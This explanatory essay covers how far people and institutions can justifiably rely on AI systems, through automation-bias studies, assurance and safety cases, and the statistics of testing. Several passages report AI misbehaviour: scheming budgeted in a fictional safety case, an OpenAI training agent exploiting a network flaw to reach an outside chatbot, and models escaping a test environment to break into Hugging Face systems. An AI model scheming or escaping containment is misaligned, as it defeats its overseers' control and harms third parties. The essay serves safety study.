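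Evidence can also go out of date. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives a formal semantics of justified reliance, a mathematically exact account of when an AI system may rely on a message and act on it. In the paper's main example, an AI agent is helping a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but it no longer justifies submitting the application.

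Alglave and Cousot therefore distinguish a reliable claim from justified reliance on it. Roughly, a claim is reliable if the system actually asserts it and if accepted knowledge of the subject, the sources and the messages in use all support it without also supporting its denial. Relying on the claim is justified only if, in addition, the evidence is current, whoever acts has the authority to do so, and the proposed action passes its own check. At the border, a laboratory report may be true of the version the laboratory tested, but if the company installed an update on Tuesday, the report does not justify relying on the system on Wednesday. Even a current report does not give a junior officer the authority to launch a missile.

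They also conclude that an automatic safeguard with only partial information should let an action through only if the action would be acceptable in every possible situation that fits what the safeguard can observe. If a bomber and an airliner with a broken transponder would produce the same radar track, the safeguard must block the missile. This is stricter than the threshold rule, which would permit the launch if the airliner were improbable enough. But the safeguard depends on the list of possible situations, the rules about authority and the subject knowledge that its designers supply. The semantics does not verify any of these, so a situation that nobody listed can still lead to a disaster.

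### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they rely on it well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or have to use one they distrust. Their paper reviews 22 experiments that measured behaviour. In most of these, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer.

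Ten of the studies used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final answer. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance. This can give people too much credit. An officer who recognises a bomber before the system flags it scores as relying appropriately, even if the officer never looked at the flag.

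Another ten studies used the "appropriateness" view, which covers only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. It yields two rates: how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer despite wrong advice. The remaining two studies used the "dominance" view, which concerns whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision.

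All of these scores depend on whether the advice was correct in the particular case, which participants often could not know. Suppose an officer needs p to exceed 0.99 and acts on a flag, and flags of this kind are right 999 times in 1,000. If this one is wrong, the experimenter records over-reliance, even though the officer's reliance was justified. The scores help show whether people can tell good advice from bad, but they do not measure how well people used the evidence they had.

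The participants also do not resemble the officer much. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Raees and Papangelis find that methods making people think before accepting advice tended to improve reliance, while several common kinds of explanation had no clear effect.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested for it in a game played for money. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023), by the same researchers, describes the planned game. One player either keeps a sum or hands all of it to a partner. Money handed over triples, and the partner either keeps everything or returns half. A player who hands over 10 euros ends up with 15 or nothing, so the gain, B, is 5 and the loss, C,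 is 10. Handing over the money is therefore profitable on average only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to return half. In one round, players received advice about a new partner, based on that partner's past decisions. They believed the advice came from an expert or from an AI.

Klingbeil and colleagues found that just knowing advice came from an AI caused people to over-rely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, which often harmed them and sometimes harmed others. Since nobody could know in advance what a partner would do, the researchers planned to treat following counterintuitive advice as the sign of excessive trust. That is reasonable here, because players saw the advice only once and had no evidence that it was better than their own judgement. It would be a bad test of a system with a proven record, whose advice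 is most valuable when it corrects a mistaken intuition.

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment is closer to the border example. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They then usually received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had supposedly been tested extensively.

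The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. These figures fit their theory but do not directly show over-reliance, because they include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones.

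Kahn and colleagues separated these cases when they repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the totals include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

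The cadets also responded to evidence of testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. The public switched about equally often in both conditions (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). If soldiers can learn to respond to evidence of testing, publishing it may do some good. But Kahn and colleagues cannot show that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years after the public did, and scored 77 per cent when practising the task, against the public's 52. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

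Both groups rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but concede that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. Another reason for caution is that if right and wrong advice were equally common, as the design suggests, the advice was no better than chance, and people who ignored it lost nothing on average.

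More accurate systems may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Checking less as a system improves can be sensible, since each check then catches fewer errors. It becomes dangerous if officers still check less after the enemy changes tactics or the company changes the software.

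People who use AI assistants to answer questions show similar patterns. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, describes Wharton School research in which people tended to adopt an AI's answers without thinking critically, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and significantly less accurate when it was wrong. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants worked with an assistant on science trivia and medical diagnoses, and relied on it less appropriately when their trust was very high or very low. Arguments for the assistant's answer helped when trust was low, as did arguments against it when trust was high. An explanation that corrects one officer's under-reliance could therefore worsen another's over-reliance.

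*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) is the experiment most directly relevant to assured reliance. Participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. When they had a poor AI adviser and did not know its quality, they did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered once the researchers disclosed the adviser's true accuracy. However, the researchers had nothing to sell, whereas the ministry gets its figures from the company.

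### The reported 20 seconds per target in Gaza

The reports of 20-second decisions in Gaza, which look like a clear case of automation bias, are disputed. Marijan cautions that they may not be representative. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, say that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They argue that the use of Lavender, one of the systems involved, reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without records of how long operators took and what they checked.

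The two accounts would call for different remedies. If operators were deferring to the machine out of habit, training and more time might help. If commanders had decided to accept a low p, even perfectly calibrated operators could have approved many wrong targets, because the error would be in the threshold. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) describes over-reliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust, but soldiers under orders may over-rely on a system they do not trust.

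More time would help only if operators used it to check whether the target was a fighter. The reported check of the target's sex would barely raise the probability that the recommendation was right, because almost any male civilian whom the system had wrongly marked as a fighter would pass it.

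## Claims about a system and the argument for them

An officer who applies the threshold rule needs to know how likely a flag is to be right, and much of that estimate comes from the company. If the company tells the ministry only that its system is safe, the officer learns nothing useful. Assured reliance requires a claim that someone could show to be false, and an argument for it that others can examine.

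### What makes a claim testable

A testable claim names a version of the system, a setting of use, a measurable property, a threshold and a period of validity. For the border system, "the system is safe" might become "Version 4.2, with its current settings and radar, will wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the airliners that fly within 100 kilometres of the border, in any weather, between 1 March and 31 August." If 30,000 airliners pass in those six months, three false flags are enough to refute the claim. This claim covers only false flags, so the ministry would need a second one about missed bombers.

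Suppose that in June the system flags an airliner as a bomber and fighters intercept it. If the claim named no version, the company could blame an update from May. If it named no setting, the company could say it never meant the system for dust storms. If the company promised only "safety", it could point out that the system carries no weapons and that an officer ordered the interception. Without a threshold, it could call the error one of the rare mistakes every classifier makes, and without a period, it could say the claim was true two years ago, before the airlines changed their routes.

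*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a worked example with most of these parts. RobotCorp, an invented company, makes robots that share a workspace with people and wants an AI agent to write their software. The top claim is that, over the next three months, the agent, including any updates, has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. RobotCorp identifies the agent by its model version, its permissions and the software around the model. After any update, the agent can only propose code until RobotCorp has repeated the validation.

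Even this wording leaves room for excuses. The claim covers harm over the next three months, but the definition counts harm over the robots' lifetime. If code from the second month injures two workers in the third year, RobotCorp could argue that the claim was true or that it was false.

Some claims should expire very quickly. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, treat a verified claim as the smallest unit of trustworthiness and argue that occasional audits cannot keep up with AI agents that change quickly and start other agents. They want organisations to recheck claims continually against logs and tests, as security teams already do with computer networks. A border system that changes twice a year needs less frequent checks, although the traffic around it can change at any time.

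AI companies' own claims vary widely in precision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company does not deploy models above a certain capability level until their risks are "sufficiently minimized", which on its own sets no threshold. OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

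OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, contains a claim that is much easier to test. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anyone with access could time this, but the 35 seconds don't include the time before someone gives the order. On 20 September, an AI agent in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

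### How an assurance case works

Nobody can observe next summer's flights yet, so the company has to argue for its claim about them in an assurance case. It starts with the top claim and works out what would have to be true for that claim to hold. These conditions become sub-claims, which the company divides further until each is narrow enough for evidence such as a test report or a log to support it.

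Whenever the author divides a claim into sub-claims, they also have to explain why the sub-claims are enough to establish it. This explanation is the argument, and it is easy to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise one AI safety framework for basing the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them.

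The author writes down the argument's assumptions so that others can question them. The author and any reviewers then look for defeaters. A defeater might be a reason to think that a claim is false, that a test was faulty, or that a sound test does not show what the author thinks it shows. The author answers each defeater or records it as open.

Barrett and colleagues divide RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 like a budget. Half goes to harms that involve human malice. They split the rest equally between harms from the agent's mistakes and harms from scheming, which means that the agent secretly pursues an aim its owner does not share:

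1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

They justify adding these figures by arguing that every harmful event belongs to exactly one branch. A gap between branches would be more serious than an overlap, which only makes the total too cautious by counting an event twice. For example, if an employee and a scheming agent sabotage a robot together, the team that studies malice and the team that studies scheming may each leave the case to the other. Barrett and colleagues have a rule that assigns each mixed case to its dominant cause, but they record as a defeater that they have not tested it.

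### A small case for the border system

Engineers usually draw assurance cases as diagrams, in one of two common notations. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) has separate types of box for claims, arguments and evidence. In goal structuring notation (GSN), these are called "goals", "strategies" and "solutions", and further symbols mark context and assumptions. Feakins and colleagues cite a finding from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Some versions of CAE also have standard types of argument. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, as in RobotCorp's budget. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, which requires a reason to think the two are alike.

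A small case for the border system could use both. The top claim, or goal, is the one about 1 in 10,000 airliners. The argument, or strategy, lets past flights stand in for future ones, and it needs three sub-claims:

1. On recorded radar tracks from this border, version 4.2 wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 airliners.
2. The recorded flights resemble those expected between March and August in aircraft type, route and weather.
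3. Nobody will change the model, its settings or the radar in that time without repeating the tests.

A laboratory's test report supports the first sub-claim, and a comparison of the recordings with airline schedules and weather data supports the second. The evidence for the third is a log of changes that the ministry's own staff can read. The case depends on the assumption that the recordings identify every aircraft correctly.

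A reviewer objects that the company trained the model on some of the tracks in the laboratory's test, so the model may have memorised them. The laboratory repeats the test with 60,000 airliner tracks recorded after training ended and finds one false flag. This answers the objection about memorising, but how firmly such a count supports a rate for future flights is a statistical question.

Then the company's engineer reports that the classifier labels the new regional jet as a bomber. If these jets make up one flight in 50 and the system flags all of them, its false-flag rate will be at least 1 in 50, which is 200 times the limit. The recordings contain no such jets, so the second sub-claim fails, and further tests on old tracks cannot make it true. The company could retrain the model and test it again, or end the period of validity before the jet enters service.

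The company could also exclude the jet from the claim. That might make the claim true, but the jet's passengers would be in as much danger as before unless officers received new orders about such flags. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to ask whether a case has become coherent "only by narrowing the system boundary". Until the company acts, the defeater stays open and nobody should rely on the top claim.

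### From British nuclear plants to frontier AI

An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including offshore energy, aviation, car making and healthcare, later adopted them. Safety cases suit regulators who set a goal and leave the operator to show how a particular plant meets it. For example, the regulator asks the operator to show that radiation will stay behind a wall, rather than prescribing the wall's thickness.

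Two papers from 2024 brought the idea of safety cases to frontier AI. In March, Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) proposed a six-step method. Developers first describe everything they intend to deploy and where it will operate. They then replace the vague claim that it will not cause a catastrophe with concrete ones, for instance that the model's weights, the numerical settings fixed in training, will not leave the server. In October, Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) related safety cases to the safety frameworks that AI companies had begun to publish. A safety framework is a policy for a whole company, whereas a safety case assesses one system. Developers could use a safety case to explain how they had followed their framework.

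Feakins and colleagues report that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks, although the Anthropic document they cite dates from 2024. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming for Gemini 2.5. According to Barrett and colleagues, the claim was that scheming could not lead to severe harm when Google used the model internally. The argument was that a model would need to be very good at acting unnoticed and to have a basic understanding of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 did not have both abilities.

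Barrett and colleagues tried to use this case for RobotCorp but could not, because it depended on Google's own oversight of the model, which customers do not get when they buy it. The case also left "severe harm" undefined, and reviewers took the term to mean losses above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply safety cases for models as components, as other safety-critical industries do, and state the conditions of use under which each claim holds. The same problem would arise at the border if the company had tested its system with its own experts at the screens.

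OpenAI's interest in safety cases grew after July 2026, when its models escaped from the environment meant to contain them during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

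The November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and sets out several layers of safeguards for each stage. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. As 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. After release it depends more on alignment, so the argument for safety changes from stage to stage.

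### Finding no fault and designing for safety

Feakins and colleagues, safety and law researchers at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In their view, safety cases for frontier AI typically say that a system is safe to deploy because its developer tested it and found no fault. Safety engineers build the argument for a system's safety throughout its life, from first design to retirement. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made during development. Engineers also test the engines, for example against bird strikes, but those tests are only part of the argument.

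For a frontier model, the argument would begin before training. Developers might change the training data to limit what the model learns about biological weapons, or consider the risk of a design whose reasoning is harder to follow, and they would record their reasons. The argument would continue through testing and monitoring until they withdrew the model. In the border case, engineers listing hazards at the design stage would have asked which new aircraft the airlines had ordered. They could then have obtained radar data on the regional jet before training the classifier, whereas testers with old recordings could not have found the problem.

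The comparison with engines has limits. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will affect an engine, but AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, so they have to depend more on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work for frontier AI. Their example in GSN also starts from the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", without specifying a version of the system, a threshold or a time period.

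OpenAI's September guidelines address part of the criticism, since they apply during training. However, Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate phases, because decisions in one phase affect the others. A review at each of OpenAI's three stages could have the same weakness if nobody examines the stages together.

### Paper safety and the Nimrod inquiry

Safety engineers speak of "paper safety" when a safety case merely confirms what an organisation has already decided. The best-known example is the safety case that BAE Systems completed for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. Not long afterwards, in September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

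Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case should have identified the danger but did not. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and the military team responsible for the aircraft signed off the safety case.

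Ryan Greenblatt expects AI companies to produce bad safety cases too. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a post for Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works, he argues that writing a safety case has "bad epistemic effects" on researchers because they have to argue that a model is safe. He thinks the company would very likely go ahead even without a good case, and would press the researchers to make the case look good. He would prefer companies to publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents and interviews with employees, for independent experts to review.

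Greenblatt also raises an objection to his proposal, which is that developers should carry the burden of proof, and that the choice of document affects the conclusion when evidence is scarce. A failed safety case suggests that the company should stop, while a risk report that finds no compelling evidence of danger suggests that it may continue. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that a poor safety case would alarm anyone into strong action. He would let developers include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it. One reader replied that changing the name would do little to make a company's researchers write more openly about extreme dangers.

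Haddon-Cave himself wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected that method. They reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case already requires gathering evidence of risk throughout development, and that his complaint applies to paper safety. This answers his point about method but not his point about incentives. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Greenblatt argues that companies will not hold back from building very powerful AI for lack of a safety case, and that the more responsible ones probably should not hold back either.

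OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, but only after an agent had reached the internet. This shows that a company will stop after an incident. Under the November document, OpenAI may also halt training or withhold a release when the evidence of safety is insufficient. Doing so would be a better test of Greenblatt's prediction.

In Barrett and colleagues' trial, trying to write a safety case made the team more cautious. They could not justify general use of the agent at RobotCorp, so they changed the question to whether the company should pay for further work on safeguards. This is only weak evidence against Greenblatt's worry, because RobotCorp is fictional and nobody stood to lose money.

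They also propose a remedy for paper safety, which they consider more urgent now that AI can write coherent cases that no human has understood. The decision-maker would have to explain the case, predict how it would change if some evidence weakened, defend it without AI help, and find the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

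### Confidence and numerical targets

RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 is a claim about the agent. How confident anyone should be in the argument for that figure is a separate matter, and it affects the total risk. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, and that the probability of harm would then be 1 in 100. The overall probability is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199,

or about 1 in 5,000, twice the figure in the claim. Below a certain point, lowering the claimed risk achieves little unless the argument also becomes more secure.

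Authors can express confidence as a probability, as in this calculation, or list the remaining doubts and judge how serious each is. They can also weigh individual pieces of evidence. A test result supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If safe systems always pass a test and unsafe ones pass half the time, a pass raises a 50 per cent probability of safety to only 67 per cent. An earlier review of the Gemini case, led by Barrett, used this approach and found that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities needed for scheming.

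For RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters and rate the severity of each. They had replaced the argument attacked by one defeater, and the other 17 remained open or unresolved. They do not take an open defeater as a sign that the case will fail, since it may only show where the case needs more evidence. But one defeater they rate as high severity challenges the claim that they have identified all remaining risks. Long use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee, and Barrett and colleagues do not think better evidence or arguments can remove this doubt.

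Another open defeater is that the draft neither derives the 1 in 10,000 risk level nor assesses confidence in it. Without a derivation, an outsider cannot tell why this level is acceptable or how the safeguards would achieve it. The draft also allows a probability of 1 in 40,000 for all harm from scheming, but assigns all of it to harm through the robots' software, leaving none for harm that the agent does directly to RobotCorp's own systems. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet settled how to divide the figure.

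RobotCorp might hope to reach 1 in 40,000 by combining safeguards, such as code review and physical limits on the robot. If two safeguards each fail once in 200 times, independently of each other, both fail once in 40,000 times. But if whatever makes one fail also makes the other fail, both may fail almost once in 200 times. Barrett and colleagues list shared failures among the parts of their code review as an open defeater and rate it as high severity.

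At the border, state A could base its target on the number of interceptions it is prepared to risk. With 30,000 airliners every six months, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about three false flags in that time. If officers who look at the raw radar recognise 99 out of 100 wrongly flagged airliners, fighters will intercept one about every 17 years. State B, whose citizens may be on board, can object that this is too often. It can also ask for the evidence behind the figure of 99 out of 100, because a dust storm that causes the classifier to misidentify an airliner may mislead the officer too.

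## How much tests of an AI system can show

The laboratory replayed 60,000 airliner tracks through the border system and found one false flag. That is well below the company's claimed maximum rate of 1 in 10,000, but a system with a higher rate than the company claims might have got the same result by luck. Statisticians can calculate how likely such a system would be to do so, using assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

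### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails each test with probability p, and that the tests are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for the next. The system passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

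Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who runs n tests without a failure can claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the true failure rate is at most 3/n. This rule of three holds because a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all n tests. To support a claim that the border system fails at most once in 1,000 cases, a tester would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

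If one test fails, the tester uses the probability of at most one failure, which is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this to 0.05 makes np about 4.74 instead of 3. The same method gives the numbers for further failures:

| Failures found | Tests needed to claim 1 in 1,000 | Tests needed to claim 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 | about 47,500 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |

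The laboratory's single false flag in 60,000 tracks therefore narrowly supports the company's claim. With a second false flag, the result would have fallen just short of supporting it.

Ninety-five per cent confidence means that a system too poor to meet the claim would rarely do so well. It does not mean that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true. With enough attempts, though, poor systems can do well by chance. Suppose the company has 20 versions that all fail exactly once in 1,000 times, and runs 3,000 tests on each. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one version has no failures. If the ministry sees only that version's results, the 95 per cent figure is meaningless, so it needs to know about every test the company ran, including those it discarded.

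A good system can also fail by chance. A system that fails once in 2,000 times fails half as often as a claim of 1 in 1,000 allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a much better system than it claims to have, or pay for more tests.

Missed bombers are harder to test for than false alarms. To show that the system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the ministry would need about 3,000 tracks of hostile aircraft. If 1 per cent of flights are hostile, it would have to record 300,000 flights, which would take five years at 60,000 a year.

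### Where the counting runs out

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

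The same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this level of reliability in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running day and night, testers could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

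Testing faster than real time helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 months. They did not think this would help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. It would help more with the border system, because a laboratory can replay a year of radar tracks in much less than a year.

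Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible. The doubt then concerns the test equipment and whatever decides which answers are correct. At the border, answers are checked against a record of what each aircraft really was. If this record is wrong for one aircraft in 1,000, it is wrong for about 60 of the laboratory's 60,000 tracks, so it can't settle a claim that allows only six errors. Some of the system's correct answers may be counted as mistakes, and mistakes that the system and the record share may be missed.

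Littlewood and Strigini's original paper also gives a simple way to think about a clean record. Someone who starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance that it survives another t hours at

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Without strong prior reasons to think a program is reliable, an observer who has watched it run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it only a one-half chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch a billion such hours.

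A good design process might supply those reasons, but track records are usually short. If a method has succeeded in all n of its uses so far, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a company that has delivered eight excellent systems and no bad ones has a 90 per cent chance of delivering an excellent ninth. This assumes that the ninth system resembles the other eight, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

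Repairing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because testers tend to start by finding the faults that cause errors most often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time.

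### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

Driverless cars are the best public example of an AI system with a long record. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do that.

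That figure assumes perfect results. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to measure that rate to within 20 per cent. This would take the same fleet about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has now driven almost exactly the distance in the first calculation while running a taxi service. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) records that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. The Waymo may not have been to blame, but the human death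 rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths alone.

Another man died in Dallas in August 2026 when a car knocked him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). His death came after the period these data cover.

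The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out at about three such crashes instead of an expected 58. Crashes with any reported injury were down by 82 per cent.

These are the company's own calculations, though it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, did a separate study using about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

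Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that death rates would be very hard to test and that injury rates would take far less driving. But most of this evidence came from cars that were already carrying the public. It would be wrong for an air force to learn in the same way how often a system leads it to shoot down airliners.

### Whether the tests resemble the use

The rule of three treats each test as a random draw from the situations that the system will meet. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into one for another. For instance, Waymo's record provides little evidence about driving in snow, because the cities in its data get hardly any.

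In the border case, the recordings did not include the new regional jet, so no number of tests on them would have revealed the problem. Unlike the weather, state B's pilots might also try to defeat the classifier. If state B discovers that the classifier mistakes bombers flying at a certain height and speed for airliners, it can fly all its bombers that way. The system could then miss every bomber in a real attack, even if it had passed 3,000 tests with randomly chosen hostile flights.

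Tests may also not be independent. Suppose the 3,000 tracks in a test come from 100 aircraft, each flying the same route 30 times in similar weather. If the classifier gets one of an aircraft's flights right, it will probably get the other 29 right too. In the worst case, the laboratory has run only 100 useful tests, and the rule of three supports a failure rate of at most 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

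Buying a second classifier from another company would help less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that suggests the input is hard, so a separately written program is more likely to fail on it too.

### A system that changes

The count also holds only if the system stays the same. An AI system changes when the company retrains the model or adjusts a threshold. Its performance can also drift without any change to the software, as the radar ages or airlines buy different aircraft. Butler and Finelli noted that a system needs even more testing if its failure rate varies over time.

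Strictly speaking, an update sets the count back to zero. Engineers can sometimes argue that a small repair to ordinary software leaves the rest unchanged. This is harder to argue for a trained model, because retraining may alter millions of numerical settings. Training the classifier to recognise the regional jet could make it slightly worse at recognising something else. The laboratory can repeat its 60,000 tests after each update, but it needs a supply of new recordings. If it always uses the same tracks, the company may end up tuning the model to them.

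Waymo's cars drove their 271 million miles on a long series of software releases. Waymo combines the miles because splitting them by release would weaken the statistics, and it uses a separate safety process to judge new releases. The combined data is a reasonable basis for measuring how much harm the service has prevented so far, but it is weaker evidence about the version that someone will ride in tomorrow.

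The excellent average record of Waymo's cars did not reveal a fault in how some of them responded to school buses. These cars slowed or stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, and then drove past it. Waymo updated the software as part of a recall. In November 2026, the American road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents had happened after the month in which Waymo said it had updated every affected car.

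### Systems that recognise a test
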